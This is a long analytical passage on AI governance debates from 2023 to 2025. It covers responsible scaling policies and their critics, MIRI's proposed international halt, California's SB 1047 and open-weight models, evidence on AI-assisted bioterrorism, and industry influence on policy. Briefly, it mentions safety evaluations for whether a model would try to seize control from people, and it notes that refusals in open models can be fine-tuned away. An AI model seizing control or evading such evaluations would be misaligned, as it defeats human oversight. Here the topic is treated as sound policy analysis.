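Simeon Campos, who had spent months helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies, judged RSPs by the methods of other dangerous industries. Organisations in those industries first decide how much risk is acceptable. They then search systematically for what might go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each failure would be, and add protections until the risk falls below their limit. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactors to be designed so that core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million years.

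METR and Anthropic had started from models' abilities rather than from a limit on acceptable risk. Campos thought this left nobody able to say whether a threshold was in the right place. For example, a developer might decide to act once its model could help most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. Whether it should act sooner, when the model could help only a tenth of them, depends on how many deaths the developer is willing to risk and at what probability. Campos wanted companies to state that limit in numbers, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity.

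Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew about Anthropic's level 3. Several put the chance that such a system would cause human extinction above 1 percent a year, and the highest estimate was 5 percent. This informal poll is weak evidence about the risk, but it shows that some people who took the danger seriously found the same safeguards far from adequate. He proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate the risk using a published method.

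Campos also thought METR's escape clause left the commitments without force, because no company considers itself the reckless one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe. Meta and the French company Mistral would say they were preventing a few firms from controlling AI. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

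The comparison with nuclear power only partly supports Campos. Engineers understand how reactors work and fail, so they can defend a figure like one in a million. Nobody had comparable knowledge of large AI models in 2023, as Campos stressed, so a company that published a number might only have been presenting a guess as an estimate. Still, he was right that ignorance is a poor excuse. A developer that can't estimate the risk even roughly seems to have little basis for calling its scaling responsible.

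Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction on everybody was not acting responsibly, and he was open to another name for the policies. Karnofsky leaned the same way. OpenAI was already calling its forthcoming document a "risk-informed development policy", though for the more technical reason that a model can become much more capable without becoming much bigger.

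### Soares reads the summit policies

The British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including testing, security and vulnerability reporting. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its submission, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt policies of this kind.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had warned about superhuman AI for years, reviewed six of the seven submissions with Matthew Gray. The seventh, from Inflection, arrived too late. Soares ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, then DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, with Meta last by a wide margin. Gray rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equal but otherwise agreed with the order. Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate. He believed nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly, because any technical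 progress towards AI smarter than people carried an unacceptable risk.

Even so, he did not want companies to withdraw the policies. He thought it was good that they had begun to write down when they would pause, and that tests for dangerous abilities were at least harmless and might show sooner that a shutdown was necessary. Campos was more hostile, and expected RSPs to do harm unless they were changed. Soares objected mainly to what companies would do when no test had found a dangerous ability. He would have preferred a developer to promise not to scale at all unless it really needed to, and to list what would count as a need.

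Soares also asked what would happen after a test did signal danger. If the leading laboratories announced that they couldn't safely proceed, small research groups might not be far behind, and the laboratories' own policies wouldn't bind those groups. He wanted governments to prepare in advance by limiting the computing power that laboratories could use, tracking advanced chips and stopping the development of better ones. He also suggested that independent actuaries estimate the risk from each laboratory, which might then have to pay the public something like an insurance premium for it. This would provide the risk estimate Campos wanted and give the companies a financial reason to care about it.

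Gray found little in the documents for a reviewer to assess. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered $20,000, but it was hard to say whether that mattered. He thought outsiders could judge a company only by what it had done elsewhere, unless it wrote something plainly foolish. This is a problem for Karnofsky's strategy, which relies on the public being able to tell a serious standard from a hollow one.

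### Who has to prove what

Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer may keep scaling until a test produces a worrying result. Many critics instead wanted to bar anyone from training a larger model without first showing that it would be safe. Much of this argument took place among readers of Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023).

Testers find only the dangers they think to look for, or as one reader put it, "Blank map is not blank territory." Another reader worried that researchers would measure whatever was easy to measure. This reader had seen the same thing in neuroscience, where researchers record reaction times and brain waves while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, then publish the results as findings about attention, though they privately admit they have no idea what attention is. Accumulating test results might similarly lead the public and the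 testers to think they understood AI much better than they did.

A small team may also have only a month to test a new model before its release. Afterwards, thousands of people build tools for it and find better ways of using it, and it may then manage tasks it failed in testing. Anthropic admitted in its policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". This was one reason for the safety buffer, which helps only if the abilities missed in testing fall within it.

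How much a clean test result should reassure people depends on how good the test is. In one exchange, Christiano said that a standard did not need to classify every system reliably, but that it did need to flag more than 90 percent of unsafe cases. If 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 of them with no false alarms, then 10 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.1 percent. A model that passes is about nine times less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, but the remaining risk is still far greater than anyone would accept from a nuclear power station. Supporters and critics can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the developer should go ahead.

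Karnofsky asked the critics how much proof they wanted. A thief might steal a model's weights, and years later someone might find a way to make the model far more dangerous. Nobody knew how to rule that out, so requiring developers to do so before scaling further would amount to an immediate pause. If critics would accept less proof, he thought a good RSP might satisfy them. Other supporters added that an RSP already puts some of the burden on the developer, which must run the tests and defend its conclusions, and that researchers might need more capable models to learn what makes them safe.

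I don't think Karnofsky's point refutes the critics, because many of them wanted an immediate pause and would have been happy to get one this way. But it does show that the question of "the burden of proof" can't be separated from the question of how much risk to accept.

Hubinger distinguished capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would ever try. He thought researchers basically knew how to do the first, but nobody could yet do the second for a model able to seize control from people. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for such models, which researchers would fill once they could test whether they truly understood what a model was doing. Under his proposal, developers could not scale past that point until researchers had filled the gap.

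A reader asked why companies should not fill the gap immediately, for example by requiring two of three named sceptical researchers to approve any future test. Hubinger had already responded to a similar suggestion, saying that any test of understanding written so early would be too easy to game. This is a good argument against a premature metric but a weaker one against a panel of sceptics. The reader doubted that any laboratory would agree to such a veto, but thought a refusal would be worth knowing about.

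### A pause with a condition attached

Hubinger supported pausing AI development and thought that RSPs were the best way to get there. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and could campaign for companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. In his view, people with no such condition really want a permanent stop. He sympathised with them but thought a stop unrealistic, because companies and governments would have to give up profits they already had. Under an RSP, they would give up only profits they might make later, which he thought people find much easier to promise.

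He expected the commitments to grow. Laboratories would sign first, governments would turn the promises into law, and the law would eventually block any model its developer did not understand. He compared this to American presidents finding it easier to win votes in Congress after they have already won some.

Some readers still defended the Future of Life Institute's original six-month pause. One agreed that the next generation of models probably would not threaten humanity's survival, but could not put the chance below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation posed a substantial risk of extinction, but that if it did, the world had mostly lost already, since no government was ready to deal with it.

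Christiano made the larger claim that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. A sceptical reader found this wild, arguing that a pause of a few years would not be enough if making AI safe turned out to be extremely hard. The reader guessed that the policies would reduce risk by a factor of about 1.15, and later raised the guess to 1.25. Christiano explained that he was imagining RSPs backed by international regulation, which could keep a dangerous industry paused for much longer than a few years. That backing makes the claim more plausible, but it also means most of the benefit comes from governments. Christiano said that voluntary action would not be enough.

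At the start of 2025, a reader returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* and judged that its plan looked worse than before. Anthropic still had not added its requirements for level 4, and there seemed to be no likely way to get reasonable policies from 80 percent of companies in time. Even if those companies adopted such policies, durable regulation of American companies seemed unlikely to follow. The reader thought that voluntary RSPs had never been pauses done right, though RSPs enforced by international regulation might be. Hubinger answered that his plan had always included government action. That was true, but the plan was not doing well, because its first step was going slowly and its second depended on an unwilling government.

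### Floor or ceiling

Replying to the charge that RSPs legitimized scaling, Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might treat the companies' policies as sufficient and refrain from regulating, or simply copy them into law. But he thought this danger was fairly small. If there was strong political support for going further than companies wanted, lawmakers would treat the industry's standards as a minimum and build on them. If there wasn't, the public would at least have standards that included conditional pauses, which he thought better than nothing.

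Karnofsky's argument is weak in that he took the amount of political support as given, while his critics thought the standards would change it. A reader of Hubinger's article argued that the chance of a moratorium depended partly on what people like Hubinger said about it, and that every time Anthropic or ARC Evals called stronger measures unrealistic, those measures became a little less realistic. Campos expected companies to promote a weak version of RSPs and policymakers to accept it, since few policymakers could judge the details that separated it from a strong one. The weak standard would then keep stricter ones from being adopted.

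Karnofsky had reasons beyond tactics for not campaigning for an immediate pause. He feared that campaigners would get only a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others, or a law might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving their algorithms and stockpiling chips, making progress extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought that an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement at first. He thought it would be bad to have one that rested on executive orders, was patchily enforced and had a good chance of being cancelled by the next president. He held both opinions loosely. He also thought that somebody should be campaigning for a pause, but this left open whether his former colleagues would fund such a campaign.

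He was uncomfortable opposing an improvement merely because others might mistake it for a solution. He thought critics should accept it and then argue that it was not enough. One critic replied that if people did mistake it for a solution, it would not have been an improvement.

### MIRI's international halt

The pause advocates of 2023 were often vague about what they wanted governments to enact. MIRI later published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

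The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the computation the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models.

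To enforce the limit, governments would locate advanced chips and send inspectors to check how they were being used. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, the coalition would also ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect.

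Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years unless they also enforced it elsewhere. They acknowledged that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

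The proposal closely resembles the pause that Karnofsky had said he would choose if everyone shared his views. He too would have stopped the scaling of general models, production of the chips most useful for training them, and research on better algorithms, and he thought decades might be the right length. The proposal also addresses much of what he feared about partial pauses, since it covers chips and algorithms and extends to countries that would rather not join. Karnofsky and MIRI agreed much more on what the world should do than on what to ask for while the world was unwilling to do it.

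### When standards would do more harm than good

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far apart they are. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with no measures, 18 percent with voluntary standards alone, and 10 percent under a strict law that has a 40 percent chance of passing. Without standards, the overall risk is 16 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20). If standards leave the law's chances unchanged, they reduce the overall risk by 1.2 percentage points, to 14.8 percent.

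If the standards also make the law less likely, each percentage point they take off its chances adds 0.08 points of risk, because the world becomes one point more likely to face a risk of 18 percent instead of 10. A 15-point drop in the law's chances, from 40 percent to 25, would cancel the standards' gain of 1.2 points, so they do net harm only if they lower its chances by more than that.

If the strict law would bring the risk down to 2 percent, each lost point costs twice as much, and the break-even falls to 7.5 points. In general it is

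(1 − *p*) × (*N* − *S*) ÷ (*S* − *L*),

where *p* is the law's chance of passing without standards, and *N*, *S* and *L* are the risks with no measures, with standards alone and under the law.

People who expect a great deal from a strict law should therefore worry more about anything that endangers it. This applies to MIRI's researchers, who regard a halt as the only acceptable protection and expect little from company standards. If standards alone don't reduce the risk, they are harmful if they damage the law's prospects at all.

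The law's chance of passing matters just as much. Somebody who gives the 2 percent law only a 5 percent chance should want standards even if they were certain to prevent the law, because the risk is 18 percent with standards and 19.1 percent when waiting for the law without them. The same holds for any chance below about 11 percent. Hubinger thought a full stop unrealistic, so he had little reason to fear that RSPs would prevent one. Leahy and Gabe had more reason, because they thought a stop might become possible if enough experts asked for it.

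Karnofsky and Christiano would also dispute the direction of the effect, because they expected standards to make regulation more likely. If standards raised the first law's chances from 40 percent to 50, the overall risk would fall to 14 percent. Christiano's tenfold reduction would cut the risk from 20 percent to 2, as the stricter law does in the example, but he hoped to achieve it by building on RSPs. For him, opposing the standards would mean giving up one of the better routes to that law.

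The calculation assumes that standards affect only whether the law passes, but Campos was at least as worried about what it would contain. With the original numbers, standards would have no net benefit if the chance of a law stayed at 40 percent but lawmakers copied so much from the companies that the law reduced the risk to 13 percent instead of 10.

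## 2023 to 2024: open-model developers object to compliance costs

Pause advocates complained that safety standards were too lenient on the leading laboratories, while developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, feared that compulsory standards would be too demanding for everyone else.

In their campaign, open-model developers usually treated two separate objections as one. The first was that tests, audits and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of its budget. The second was that a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall them, monitor how people use them or switch them off, however much it spends on compliance. Meta, which gave away its Llama models, faced only the second problem, since it could easily afford an auditor but could not take back a released model. A start-up that sells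 access to a model on its own servers may face only the first, because it keeps full control of the model.

### The case against regulating development

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) attacked the licensing proposals of *Frontier AI Regulation* in the month they appeared. Howard, an AI researcher, compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that a regulator who insists that the model itself be safe therefore has to keep it from the public and leave people with a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Employees of a few companies would still have the full model, and could increase their lead by studying it, retraining it and using it to build the next one. A licensing board that decided who could join them would be an obvious target for capture.

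Howard also thought the restrictions would fail. Thieves can copy weights as easily as any other file, and he estimated that an organisation could train its own powerful model for about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Volunteers might also pool their gaming computers to train one. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor what people did on their personal computers.

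The two parts of Howard's argument don't fit together well. If so many organisations could get a powerful model, a handful of companies would not control the technology for long. Howard answered that the rich and the ruthless would get the full models while law-abiding people went without. That would be bad, but control would be less concentrated than he had warned.

He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI. They could hold users liable for harm, require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. This approach suits hospitals and banks, which regulators can find and fine. It would do less to stop terrorists, because lawsuits will not deter them, so stopping them would depend largely on how well governments can secure the equipment.

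More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that the wrong regulation could concentrate power. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the research team Google Brain, and an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Raji and Kak, who had criticised the big laboratories on different grounds, also signed. The coalition extended well beyond companies with a financial stake, though its members admitted that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, warned more specifically in a statement to the Senate that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers".

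Ng and LeCun also questioned their opponents' motives. In October 2023, Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). LeCun accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" (Fortune, 2023).

They had some evidence from an earlier article in Fortune (2023), which quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He thought it would soon be obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed. His admission shows that secrecy served OpenAI's business, but not that anyone had invented the danger. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, since strict rules on releasing weights would have hurt it more than its closed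 rivals.

### California's SB 1047

The argument turned to a specific bill in 2024, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have made much of the standards-first strategy compulsory for developers of the most expensive models.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

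A developer that could rule this out had to certify that to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to write a safety plan, secure the model and build in a way to shut it down. They could not begin training if the remaining risk was still unreasonable.

Ng attacked an early draft of SB-1047 in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He asked how a team could swear to the harms its model might cause when leading researchers did not know what those harms were. He also objected to the new agency's power to charge fees and to change the point at which a modified model came under its supervision. He pointed out that open-source teams often have no revenue and could not pay the lobbyists, auditors and lawyers they would need. Howard made similar complaints to the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI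 and decrease safety*.

Legislators conceded many of these points. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they removed the criminal penalties for perjury, replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of the original draft's "reasonable assurance". They also dropped the benchmark test. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as passed by both houses in August, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, by training it further on new data, took over the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

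The remaining duties were substantial. Developers had to publish a redacted safety plan, test for critical harms before release, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

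In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the main thing the bill added to existing law was transparency. California already held people responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care, so a developer whose carelessness helped someone commit mass murder might have been sued even without the bill.

### The same cost for three developers

To illustrate the objection to compliance costs with an invented figure, suppose staff, testing, audits and legal advice cost every regulated developer $5 million a year.

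| Developer | Annual spending | Cost as a share of spending if the law covers everyone | Cost as a share of spending with a $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer (largest training run $8 million) | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| Challenger (largest training run $110 million) | $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Giant (largest training run $1 billion) | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

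The threshold spares the small developer a cost that might have put it out of business, but it doesn't help the challenger, which still spends 100 times as large a share of its budget on compliance as the giant does. It also gives growing companies a reason to keep their training runs just below the threshold. A developer that enlarged a planned run from $99 million to $101 million would pay $2 million for the extra computing and another $5 million for compliance.

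Even so, a company that can raise $110 million for one training run can probably find another $5 million. A high threshold also limits the burden, because $5 million is at most 5 percent of what a newly regulated developer spends on training. If compliance cost $30 million instead, it would take 15 percent of the challenger's budget, and investors might well hesitate. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the actual cost of compliance, which neither side established.

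Estimates for other AI rules are much lower. AEI, a free-market think tank, cited an estimated first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810 per business for California's rules on automated decision-making, based on an assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour. SB 1047 would have cost far more, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is harder than changing some software. But even $30,000 is a lot for a volunteer project, which is a good reason to have a threshold.

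Companies that fine-tuned other people's models had a stronger complaint. A $5 million compliance bill would add 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million fine-tuning project. The threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have protected most of these companies at first. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, and compliance would add about 17 percent. The burden would reach 50 percent only after the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

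Because SB 1047 had a dollar minimum, cheaper computing would have helped companies training new models. If the price halved, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. The minimum would therefore have exempted companies that crossed the computing threshold because training had become cheaper. This deals with one weakness in the claim by Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, that frontier rules would favour start-ups. The benchmark test in the March version would have had the opposite effect, since it could have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one.

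Levine's claim holds for the small developer in the table, but the advantage is tiny, because costing a giant 0.025 percent of its budget doesn't help anyone compete with it. He was wrong about the challenger, and Raji had the better argument. Lawmakers can reduce the challenger's problem by basing duties on a company's revenue. California's later law, SB 53, reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

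Levine also overlooked how much small companies depend on models that large ones give away. Suppose 1,000 start-ups each save $50,000 a year by using a free model. If the law led its developer to stop publishing weights, the start-ups would together lose $50 million a year. That is ten times the developer's compliance bill, even though the law doesn't regulate any of the start-ups. A threshold cannot prevent this loss, so the effect on small companies depended heavily on whether large developers could still publish their models.

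### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive customer, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. It gives up all three powers when it publishes the weights. Anthropic's Amodei was still making this argument against open models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters see this loss of control as the great strength of open models, because no company controls who may use them.

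The March version of SB 1047 was especially awkward for open developers. It counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned a model, and it could require a shutdown switch, which nobody can build into copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly starting an AI company, warned that programmers would not build on a model that somebody might turn off.

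Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. This largely answered Li's objection, since downloaded copies would keep working. According to the California State Assembly, the 2025 draft of SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 from the start, thought the amendments left the main problem in place. He pointed out in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions of their models would not cause a catastrophe. Developers of both closed and open models can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune the refusals away. To release an open model responsibly, its developer would have to show that it was safe without the refusals, perhaps by leaving dangerous material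 out of its training data.

Ball worried that making a model harder to tamper with might make it less useful, and the bill did not specify how much usefulness a developer should give up. Developers would also have to send the attorney general an annual assessment of how their safety plans might fall short. Ball expected this to force open developers to declare their models less secure than closed ones, which their opponents would use against them.

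The drafting added to the uncertainty. The definition of a modified model included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded cheaper modifications, the kind a terrorist would be most likely to make. Ball assumed the law would cover them, and legislators presumably intended it to.

Ball's problem was that the bill effectively banned developers, however much money they had, from publishing a model that was dangerous once someone had removed its refusals. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, considered this caution justified because the harm from an open model might be irreversible. Kohler reported that he called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Ball accepted that if models did become that dangerous, something like the amended bill would be among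 the lightest ways to deal with them. But he did not believe they had, and he thought lawmakers should act on known facts rather than on experts' guesses about the future.

### Whether open models make biological attacks easier

The best-known danger was biological, and the evidence for it had been challenged several months before Wiener introduced his bill. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science* (November 2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the paper's biological sources.

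1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if it provides information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and only if a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. If 99.9 percent of the difficulty lies in obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, a chatbot that supplies the missing knowledge removes only 0.1 percent of the difficulty.

1a3orn concluded that none of the sources passed this test. After experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic reported that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet. But it said the present effect was probably small, and it published no data. In the most frequently cited experiment, three groups of students without graduate training in science used chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four suitable viruses and gave general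 advice on obtaining one. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had made it easier.

In a second study with the same flaw, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio asked people with some training in biology to look for a way to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants used an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and another that the researchers had altered to remove its refusals and trained on virology papers. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had worked out the whole route themselves from published sources. When critics suggested that the virology papers might have supplied the dangerous information, the researchers wrote in a revised version that the extra training had made practically no difference. 1a3orn could find no experiment in the revision to support this.

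Open Philanthropy had funded much of the work. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, which employed two of the student experiment's authors, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy had either sincerely wanted to know the answer and accidentally paid for experiments that could not provide it, or had wanted respectable citations to support a ban on open models.

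In reply, one of the SecureBio authors conceded that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also accepted that, without one, the study did not show that existing open models increased the risk from non-experts, but expected future models to do so by working as cheap tutors. Someone new to a laboratory could ask a model, instead of an experienced colleague, which procedure to use or how to check that an experiment has worked. The author also found it hard to see why AI would be useless for weapons if it was going to help with drug research.

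1a3orn answered that most such questions sound innocent, so closed models would answer them too, and restricting only open models would achieve little. This is a good point about any single question, but a company that runs its own model can at least notice when one customer's innocent questions look alarming together. Nobody can do that for a copy on a private computer.

Other readers thought 1a3orn had misrepresented the policy paper, which said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the distinction between present and future models had deserved more attention, but complained that the paper predicted harm from models in the indefinite future while recommending action now.

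An employee of another research group that Open Philanthropy supported doubted that the funder had asked for these studies, since its grantees were generally free to choose their own work. 1a3orn relied on a sceptical paper whose author worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy had also funded. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy deliberately funded studies so that they could be cited, but it does not rule out bias in the choice of grantees.

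RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already running a fairer experiment, which compared teams that planned attacks using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. A commenter mentioned the experiment on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion of 1a3orn's article. RAND reported in January 2024 that the model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. RAND was also an Open Philanthropy grantee, so the funder's grants did not always lead to alarming results. However, the models in the experiment still had their safeguards, so the result is weaker evidence about open models whose safeguards people have removed.

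1a3orn was right about the evidence available in 2023, and at least one of the researchers largely agreed. But weak evidence of danger did not show that open models were safe, and a developer cannot reverse the decision to publish one. 1a3orn noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argued that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open AI helped to cure several cancers. A pandemic, however, could kill far more people. COVID-19 killed around 30 million, so if open models raised the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by just 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year. Nobody knew whether the true figure was anywhere near 0.1. By 2025, though, several companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help, so it had become harder to argue that existing models were too weak to be dangerous.

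Some of the disagreement was about secrecy. A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers sometimes withhold their best evidence because publishing it might help an attacker. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach, and should pay trusted opponents to examine their reasoning. Such a review would be a sensible condition for any funder to attach to this research, and nobody would have to publish instructions for a weapon.

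SB 1047 came close to adopting the first of 1a3orn's tests. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Developers would therefore not have been liable merely because a model repeated textbook information, though they might still have had to argue in court over how easy it was to find.

### Backers, opponents and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which makes it difficult to believe that the large companies as a group had designed the bill for their own benefit. Meta had an obvious reason to oppose it, since it published its weights. Google and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private and could easily have paid for the audits, so their opposition suggests that they saw the bill as a burden rather than as protection from competitors. OpenAI also argued that national security was a matter for the federal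 government. The companies' opposition does not prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless to competition, because a company can dislike a law that hurts its smaller rivals even more.

Anthropic fits the critics' suspicions somewhat better, since it proposed amendments, won some of them and then gave the bill measured support. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $4 million from Open Philanthropy by 1a3orn's count. But Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also supported the bill.

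The opponents included many people outside the large companies. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) cited a statement by researchers from several California universities. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi wanted a law that would help small entrepreneurs and universities, rather than big technology companies, dominate the field. Her colleague Zoe Lofgren thought the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of demonstrated ones such as misinformation and discrimination, a complaint the ethics researchers shared. Others objected that the amendments had made the bill too weak.

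The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

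Newsom mentioned the danger to innovation but not open-weight models or small developers' compliance costs. His worry about smaller models had some basis. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* later reported that most biological design tools, specialised AI programs for work such as designing proteins, were open source and lacked safeguards. A law based on training cost would miss nearly all of them. But extending SB 1047 to cover them would have removed the exemption that protected small developers, many of whom publish their models and could neither afford the audits nor recall the weights.

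## 2024 to 2025: studies of industry influence and of safety-washing

From 2024, several groups of researchers tried to measure how companies influence policy and whether their safety promises change what they do. In the fight over SB 1047, people had judged a company's motives mostly by which side it took, which reveals little about either question.

### What policy experts said about capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues reported on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The team did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

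They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby through private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power | 10 |
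| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for articles, host events and befriend journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies and investors offer campaign money or speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
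| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Staff moving between government and industry, personal networks, shared group identity, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and public relations each came up in three to six interviews.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them downplayed it. One said that AI developers were not seeking protection from rivals because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

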